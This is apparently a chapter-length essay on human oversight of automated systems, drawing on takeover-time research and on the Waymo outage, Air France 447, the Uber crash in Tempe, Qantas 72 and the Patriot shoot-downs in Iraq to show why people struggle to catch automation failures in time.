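A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put traffic lights out of action across the city. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day,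 but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the taxis to pull over. Its account does not include the number of requests or how long the taxis waited.

The cars detected that they were in an unusual situation and requested help, as designed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced its confirmation rules when it had fewer cars, and says they had worked in smaller outages. The rules had not been updated as the number of cars grew.

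Stopping and waiting is usually a reasonable precaution for one car, but hundreds of stopped cars can cause a different kind of harm. According to Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis that stopped during the power outage were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest. A remote worker who handles each request separately may not see this. More staff would shorten the queue, but they would not solve that problem or help cars that can't reach them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted cellular networks.

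Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This probably makes sense for dark traffic lights, which the cars had already crossed thousands of times. But it reduces the demand on staff by making an unfamiliar situation familiar, so it cannot help with the next event that nobody has prepared for. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the companies can handle an earthquake.

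## Allowing enough time for a person to take over

A Waymo car at a dark junction can usually wait for an answer, but a car at motorway speed or a missile battery under attack needs a person to take control in time. Takeover time runs from a failure, or a call to take control, until the person acts effectively. It can be long even when the person is watching, partly because of how automation affects the people who oversee it.

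### The tasks that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described automated industrial plants that keep an operator for emergencies. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can, leaving the operator responsible for whatever the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which often includes abnormal conditions.

Automation also removes the practice that operators need for these tasks. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so someone who has spent years watching a reliable system may control it like a novice. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more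 skill than normal. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

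Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that airline pilots sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training.

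*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers treat variation in how people work as a problem to control, although few of their procedures and automated systems would work without it. Bainbridge made the related point that procedures cannot cover every event. Organisations train operators to follow instructions, then rely on them to improvise when the instructions don't cover a situation.

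### Losing awareness of an automated process

People who watch an automated process instead of running it can lose both awareness and skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. When the expert system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. Those who kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem.

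In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. For each measure, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls.

| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
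| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The trade-off was much sharper when designers went from automating the analysis of information to automating the choice of action. In the experiments that made this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, although these figures come from at most six studies. For the vehicle recogniser, the equivalent change would be from outlining possible tanks to recommending which to strike. An operator who only approves recommendations gets less practice at choosing, and is likely to be less prepared when the recommendations become unreliable.

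*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with a simulated weapon in which a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when they still decided whether to release the weapon than under full automation.

Most of the experiments in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis used students, and none exposed participants to automation failures during training. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex system, because complex systems may differ in kind from simple ones. This is a good reason not to apply the exact correlations to a missile battery. The general pattern is still a concern, since an army would adopt a recogniser for its routine performance and might discover the drawback only when the recogniser failed.

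### How long drivers take to respond

Driving provides the most data on takeover time, because carmakers want to let people do other things until they have to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, found that earlier studies had concentrated on urgent situations, with a median takeover time of about 2.5 seconds and some times as long as 15. In their own experiment, 26 drivers took over during normal motorway driving, with no time pressure, after either watching the system or reading a newspaper. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal (2017). They were slower and varied more after reading.

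*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range of 0.69 to 19.79. Holding a phone or other device added about 1.3 seconds. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, so an unprepared driver in a first real emergency may be slower than the averages suggest.

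An organisation that allows only for the average takeover will leave many people too little time. Suppose that individual takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. At that ratio, the median driver would take 2.4 seconds.

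| Time available | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 33% |
| 5 seconds | 7% |
| 7 seconds | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | 0.16% |

When drivers have three seconds to take over, a third are late, even though the average response time is shorter than that. Making the quickest drivers quicker would lower the average without preventing any crashes. With 10 seconds, a fleet that makes 10,000 takeover requests a day would still have about 16 late takeovers. Neville Stanton says in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should allow for the full range of response times, not the mean or median.

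The slowest drivers probably take longer to take over than this curve suggests. The averages leave out drivers who never responded in the experiments, and a driver who has fallen asleep may need far longer than anyone in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues caution that their data cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule about how much time is safe.

Newer figures from real roads show faster takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained staff who were testing the cars and expected problems, so ordinary owners may respond more slowly.

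### Touching the controls and regaining control

A driver who touches the wheel may not yet understand what is happening. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish between getting ready to drive, for example by putting hands on the wheel, and deliberately controlling the car. Researchers usually count deliberate control as starting when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. Some studies found that drivers take about the same time to get physically ready in different situations, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex.

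Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency rather than a safe handover.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much time drivers need after taking over. They used ten studies that recommended a time budget, meaning the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit, and subtracted the takeover times from those budgets. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budget left another 6 seconds to steady the car and complete the manoeuvre. The estimate is rough because the studies used different speeds and standards of success, and their recommendations ranged from 7 to 15 seconds. But it suggests that drivers need most of the budget after they first act on the controls.

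Understanding the situation can take much longer in other settings. Bainbridge notes that manual operators in process plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from automation has no such preparation and must act on minimal information.

More warning is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues favour time budgets that adapt to the situation. The car would predict how long its driver needs, add a buffer, and alert the driver that far in advance. This might work for a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area, but the car has to detect that it is approaching its limit, which it fails to do when its recogniser confidently mislabels a truck in the snow.

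### Failures without a warning

Some failures trigger an alarm, as when the autopilot of Air France 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009. Others are silent, as in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, where the operator had no useful warning. In a silent failure, the person has to notice the problem before taking over. Most takeover experiments measure the time from a request or a visible hazard, so they leave out much of the time needed to notice the problem.

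*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three experiments in which researchers at Volvo Cars tested silent failures on a track. The 106 drivers supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The automation did not respond to the object, so the driver had to.

Of 76 drivers who received reminders to supervise or explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020) reports the same figures. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act, and that half an hour of reliable driving had led some to expect the car to deal with the object.

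This is a more serious problem for human oversight than slow reactions. These drivers had a clear view, knew about the system's limits, and could easily recognise a stationary car. An operator who has watched a recogniser label vehicles correctly all summer may likewise see it misidentify a truck in the snow and assume that it has information they lack. We can't infer from the track result how often that would happen, because the objects were large and the drivers had only seconds to respond.

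Errors on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs usually come without warning, because a classifier gives an unfamiliar input an ordinary label. An OOD detector can warn of some of these errors but will miss others. Bainbridge noted that automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the process is out of control. She therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", even though gradual decline is often an advantage in a human worker. If a recogniser's accuracy slowly declines as snow deepens, its operator has no clear moment at which to step in.

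### Supervising several machines

An operator who supervises several drones may also be busy with one when another needs help. In 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight while doing other tasks. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The researchers proposed that performance suffers once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time.

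A simple queueing model shows why delays grow faster than the number of machines. Suppose each drone needs help once every five minutes on average, and one operator spends an average of 30 seconds on each request, so each drone takes up 10% of the operator's time. If requests arrive at random and the time to answer them follows an exponential distribution, with many short tasks and a few long ones, the average wait is 30*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) seconds, where *ρ* is the share of time the operator is busy.

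| Drones | Operator's time in use | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 7.5 seconds |
| 4 | 40% | 20 seconds |
| 7 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 270 seconds |

Going from two drones to seven makes the wait about nine times as long, even though the operator is still free nearly a third of the time. The model also assumes that each drone needs help independently of the others, but a snowstorm could affect all of them at once.

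Silent failures add a separate delay. An operator who looks at 12 drones in turn, for 5 seconds each, takes a minute to check them all. If one drone starts to mislabel vehicles at a random moment, half a minute passes on average before the operator next looks at it. Even then, the operator may not notice the error.

### Comparing the time needed with the time available

A time budget adds up the time needed for each step of a takeover and compares the total with the time available. As an illustration, a driver might need 1 second to notice a request, 2.5 seconds to understand the scene, 1 second to decide and 1.5 seconds to act, for a total of 6 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres every second, so it would travel 200 metres during the takeover.

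Detecting a stationary obstacle 200 metres away is still not enough, because the car also needs room to brake. At a firm deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it takes about 79 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within 121 metres. That gives them 3.6 seconds after the request, but they need 6. Under the lognormal curve above, about 20% of drivers would not yet have taken over after 3.6 seconds. To allow 6 seconds and still stop, the car would have to detect the obstacle about 280 metres away. A driver can sometimes steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop, but must first check for other traffic.

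In a hypothetical air-defence engagement, a radar detects a ballistic missile 90 km away, travelling towards the battery at a constant 1.5 km per second, which gives 60 seconds until impact. The crew wants to intercept it at least 15 km away, which it will reach after 50 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1 km per second needs 15 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within 35 seconds. If the system takes 10 seconds to track and classify the object, the person has 25 seconds left.

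| Step | Driver | Air-defence operator |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Understand | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Decide | 1 second | 6 seconds |
| Act | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Total needed | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Time available | 3.6 seconds | 25 seconds |

These figures are also invented. The operator finishes with two seconds to spare. If a second object appears at the same moment, the operator needs about 20 more seconds to understand it, decide and act. A 20-second radio call to ask whether a friendly aircraft is nearby would also use up nearly all the time. Petrov could compare the satellite alarm with reports from ground radar, but an operator with 25 seconds may have to rely on the same system that produced the label. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had to make decisions under similar time pressure.

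When an operator is in the loop and must approve each shot, the battery doesn't fire if the decision comes too late, so a real missile may get through. An operator on the loop can only veto a shot, so the battery fires unless stopped in time, perhaps at a friendly aircraft. An army that gives the operator a veto has therefore chosen to risk a mistaken shot rather than a missed missile when the operator is too slow.

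Bainbridge thought that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the process. This rule is hard to apply to air defence in unfamiliar conditions, because the automatic response depends on a classification that may be wrong. Earlier detection would give the operator more time, as would a second sensor whose readings arrive with the classification. Otherwise, a commander has to decide in advance whether the battery should hold fire in conditions nobody has tested, knowing that holding fire may let some real missiles through.

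## Learning from failed handovers in aviation and driving

People may fail to take over safely even when they have enough time. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash. The operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had less than six seconds, but someone watching the road could probably have avoided the pedestrian or at least hit her at a lower speed. Detailed recordings from both crashes show where each attempt to take over failed.

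### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, describes what followed.

The A330 calculates its speed using three small tubes, called Pitot probes, that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them for up to a minute. The speed readings fell and no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight control computers also switched to a mode with fewer protections. The normal mode prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but this one doesn't. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which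 its wings meet the air, gets too steep and the wings lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time since autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the crew could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 seconds | One copilot took control and pulled the nose up. The stall warning sounded twice, briefly. | The displayed speed had collapsed. At 11 seconds the other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds". |
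| 12 to 45 seconds | The aircraft climbed above 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. | The second copilot saw the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. One speed display was correct again from 31 seconds. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. | The warning was correct, and the aircraft probably started to shake two seconds later. |
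| About 1 minute | The aircraft reached its highest point, about 38,000 feet. | All three speed displays agreed, at 185 knots. |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned. Seconds later the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. | The nose was high and the engines were near full power, yet the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea. | |

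The warning stopped because the software treats angle of attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the stall warning can't sound without valid readings. This rule prevents false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors to work, but on this flight it silenced the warning during an extreme stall. About half a minute after the captain returned, the copilot at the controls lowered the nose. The angle of attack decreased, the speed readings became valid, and the warning started again. He could easily have taken this as a sign that lowering the nose was a mistake.

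The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows a pilot how to steer, was also misleading. It disappeared and came back several times. By the BEA's reconstruction, it signalled a climb of 6,000 feet per minute for ten seconds before the stall, and of 1,400 feet per minute during most of the continuous stall warning. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack. The BEA also notes that pilots learn to see flying too fast as a serious danger, which may make it harder to recognise that an aircraft is flying too slowly.

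The situation was mild at first. In a simulation without pilot inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The crew never started Airbus's simple procedure for unreliable speed readings, which is to switch off the automatic systems, set a known pitch and thrust, and then look up more exact values in a handbook.

The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them but very little relevant practice. Each had done one simulator exercise with unreliable speed readings in the 2008–2009 training season. Only the captain's training record lists exercises at cruising altitude, including a stall at 33,000 feet, and those date from the 1990s. The copilots had practised recognising an approaching stall when they learned to fly the Airbus A320, in 1998 and 2004. An A330 flies much closer to a stall during cruise than during takeoff or landing.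 At cruising altitude, an increase of only about 1.5 degrees in the angle of attack triggers the stall warning.

Five of the six events that the BEA lists as leading to the crash of Air France Flight 447 are failures by the crew, such as inappropriate control inputs and not diagnosing the stall. *The Final Chapter*, a report in the American magazine *Flying*, also ties almost all the causes to crew training and expectations. But the BEA also asked whether another crew would have responded the same way, and its 41 recommendations to regulators and aviation authorities cover subjects including certification, simulators and cockpit design.

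### Other crews that lost their speed readings

The BEA also studied 13 other flights in which an A330 or A340 temporarily lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected every time, and nine of the crews heard stall warnings. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe range of speeds and angles. Their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning.

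These crews mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended a little until the probes cleared, which took at most three minutes and 20 seconds. That was enough, because a stable aircraft stays safe for a while even if nobody knows its speed. The crews didn't succeed by understanding the problem better. Four did not identify it correctly, and there is no sign that any of them carried out the procedure for "unreliable" speed readings. Some other pilots who had been through similar events saw no reason to use it when they were already sure that the readings were wrong.

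Thirteen safe outcomes are encouraging, but they don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If one crew in five lost control in these conditions, there would still be a 5.5% chance of 13 safe outcomes in a row. The sample also leaves out several known events because there was too little information about them.

One of the events left out is the closest match to Air France 447. In 2003, at least two probes iced over on an A330 flown by TAM, a Brazilian airline. Much like the Air France copilot, both pilots initially and mistakenly pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. They set off the stall warning several times, but each time they pushed the nose down hard. The ride was violent, but the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

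### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's one operator was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the official US investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the end, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

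| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
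| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it kept losing the best evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The unstable classifications suggest that a person walking beside a bicycle didn't fit any of the classifier's categories well, as one would expect of an out-of-distribution input. The failure to account for jaywalkers was a design choice, so better training examples for the classifier would not have fixed it.

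The situation was unfamiliar only to the software. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also had them practise on a closed course with motorised dummies. This should have been an easy case for a human overseer, who could have seen that the object was a person walking into the road.

The operator also had enough time to respond. She had a clear view of the woman, who was about 107 metres away when the car first detected her. At 44 miles per hour, a driver with the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds would have travelled about 54 metres before braking and about 28 metres more while stopping, assuming a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

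Video shows that the operator's eyes were on the bottom of the centre console from about six seconds before impact until one second before. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. Nothing went wrong that first time, and she had driven the route 73 times with the system in control, so like other overseers of reliable systems, she had a lot of evidence that looking away was safe.

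Uber's design gave the operator almost no help. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for her to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause dangerous manoeuvres. The software alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres away, and not when the delay began. Even then, it would only have slowed the car gradually, because its designers had ruled out full braking if that could not prevent the crash entirely.

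Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, citing radar interference and the possibility of conflicting braking commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, these features avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

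A second person in the car might have noticed her too. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had gone from two operators per car to one less than five months before the crash, while its competitor Cruise used two. Uber said a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it test more cars. Uber also had reason to know that operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 who had broken its rule against using phones, even though it rarely checked the video from inside its cars.

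The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's own actions. She had crossed in front of an approaching car, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment.

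### Where each attempt to catch the error failed

| Requirement | Air France 447 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The crew noticed the lost speed readings within 11 seconds but never recognised the stall | The operator looked up about one second before impact |
| Work out the right response | The crew did not lower the nose for long enough to recover | Braking was the obvious response for anyone who saw the pedestrian |
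| Have the authority to act | Yes, although both copilots moved their sticks at once near the end | Yes |
| Act in time | The aircraft was still flying normally for most of the first minute | The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact |

The Air France crew knew at once that they were in control, because conventional, rule-based automation had detected a fault in its inputs and disconnected. The disconnection met Bainbridge's demand that automation fail obviously, but the crew learned from it only that the speed readings were wrong. They then created a new and more dangerous problem, which they had to notice among chimes, a list of fault messages and misleading crossbars.

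The BEA's human-factors group listed the conditions that must hold before a crew can be relied on to handle a sudden fault. The signs must be noticeable and credible, the crew must be able to identify the problem quickly, they must have practised the first actions until they are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest doing something else. Air France 447 met at most the first of these conditions. Adding only an alarm to a machine-learning system would leave the others unmet.

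In Tempe, there was no usable handover. The software didn't treat its changing classifications as a sign of possible error, although a person reading them in sequence would have been suspicious. An alert for any object whose label kept changing might have made the operator look up several seconds earlier. But it would also have gone off for many harmless objects, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

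### A crew that recovered

On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers of Qantas flight 72, another A330, twice pushed the nose down sharply on the way from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that one of the aircraft's three flight data units had sent brief, false spikes in angle-of-attack data, and the computers had responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The second dive came less than three minutes after the first. The captain pulled back on his stick, which had no effect at first, but the pilots regained control each time. They landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive.

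The crew kept the danger caused by the software from getting worse, but no pilot could have reacted quickly enough to prevent the sudden dives, which injured 119 people, 12 of them seriously. Nobody on board could have prepared for this particular fault, which had caused such a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s.

The Qantas crew also had some advantages over the Air France crew. They were flying in daylight, and a sudden dive is hard to miss. The natural response, pulling the nose up, was the right one, whereas pilots in a stall have to push the nose down while the aircraft is already falling.

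The crews of Air France 447 and Qantas 72 both heard stall warnings, but the Qantas warnings were false. A pilot who always obeyed the stall warning, or always ignored it, would have been wrong on one of the two flights. The Qantas pilots could see that the aircraft was flying normally between the dives, which gave them independent evidence that the warnings were wrong. The Air France crew had some evidence that their warning was right, including the aircraft's rapid fall, but didn't put it together. According to the BEA, many pilots in similar speed-loss events also thought that their stall warnings were inconsistent with the situation.

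### Why accident files understate human catches

Investigators study accidents, so their files contain mostly malfunctions that people failed to correct. Suppose that pilots face 100,000 dangerous malfunctions and correct 99.9% of them, leaving 100 accidents. Pilots who faced only 200 malfunctions and corrected half would also have 100 accidents. The accident files would look the same in both cases, even though the first group of pilots is a much more reliable safeguard.

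Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents that its test cars had while driving themselves between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In one, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane, then hit a parked car. The operator may have prevented a much worse collision, but the takeover is listed only because it ended in damage.

To estimate how often people succeed, researchers have to look at ordinary flights as well as accidents. A working group of US regulators and the aviation industry reported in 2013 that airline pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one normal flight in five. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA applied that figure to about 244 million jet flights over ten years. They estimated that pilots managed a malfunction on nearly 49 million flights, compared with fewer than 400 accidents.

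These figures show why pilots should not be judged only by their accidents, but they do not measure how often pilots correct unfamiliar failures. Many malfunctions are minor faults in equipment that has a backup, and would not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing for a while. Others have a checklist that crews have practised. The figures therefore mostly describe problems familiar to both pilots and engineers.

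A better sample would include every case in which a certain fault occurred, whatever happened next. The BEA's 13 speed-loss events come close to this, and they suggest that people are fairly reliable when the fault is obvious and a simple, stable response keeps everyone safe while they work out what is wrong. Such a response works less well when many machines make it at once, as Waymo's stopped cars did. Before relying on operators to correct a vehicle recogniser in the snow, an army could look for a simple, safe response, such as holding fire on a supply road.

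### What changed afterwards and whether it worked

After the crash, Uber made changes that addressed each of the failures. The software now kept an object's previous positions when reclassifying it, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked in an emergency without the one-second delay. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited testing to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour.

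The main evidence that the new software worked is Uber's own simulation of the crash, in which the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation shows that Uber fixed the faults that led to this crash, but it does not test how the car would handle the next unfamiliar situation, because the engineers already knew what had happened when they wrote the new version. Uber also reported that the changes had not caused more unnecessary hard braking, but this result covered only the new low speed. The NTSB said that the second operator and the monitoring of attention only begin to address the problems with oversight. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division, before it had a long record of using the changes on public roads.

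Regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of Pitot probe fitted to the Air France aircraft, which made that fault less likely. Airbus changed the A330's flight control software so that false data like those on Qantas 72 would not cause another dive. Both measures reduce how often pilots have to step in, but they don't improve pilots' ability to do so.

Since 2019, a US rule has also required airlines to have pilots practise recovering from full stalls and flying by hand without reliable speed readings. Another fatal stall, in 2009, largely prompted the rule. Airline accidents of this kind are so rare that several years without one is only weak evidence that the new training works, so most of the evidence comes from simulators.

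Two studies suggest that the way pilots practise strongly affects how well they handle surprises. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as stalls. The pilots responded well when an emergency came up as it did in their regular training, but they were slower and less consistent when the same emergency took them by surprise. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues reported that pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable scenarios did better in a later surprise test than pilots who had trained with predictable ones. Unlike a drill for one known fault, varied practice may help with faults that nobody has thought of, although the researchers tested it only in a simulator.

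## Supervising a weapon in unfamiliar conditions: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Predictable drills were also a problem for the US Army crews who ran Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times the system falsely reported an enemy missile, and the people supervising it believed the report.

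### How Patriot classifies and fires

Patriot's computer compares each radar track with stored criteria for known threats. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria cover the object's flight path and other features, including whether it answers an identification signal. In this system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a radio query and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. An aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply, so IFF alone can't distinguish it from a missile.

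Engineers wrote these criteria by hand, so Patriot had no training distribution in the strict sense. But the criteria reflect the situations the engineers had in mind and can fail in others, much as a learned model does.

The next step depends on the operating mode, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop and must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the operator is on the loop and can only veto a launch. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

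John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve operators' vigilance after the shoot-downs. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where radar tracks are more numerous and ambiguous. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode too unreliable in unusual situations, and the Army at first told units not to use it. The Army changed that policy in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an interception. Hawley mainly objects that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence a decision.

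### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the second Tornado began its descent, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query, and the crew fired in self-defence.

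The criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The board also concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The transponder had worked when ground staff tested it before the engines started. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

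The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before, which probably made another missile seem more likely.

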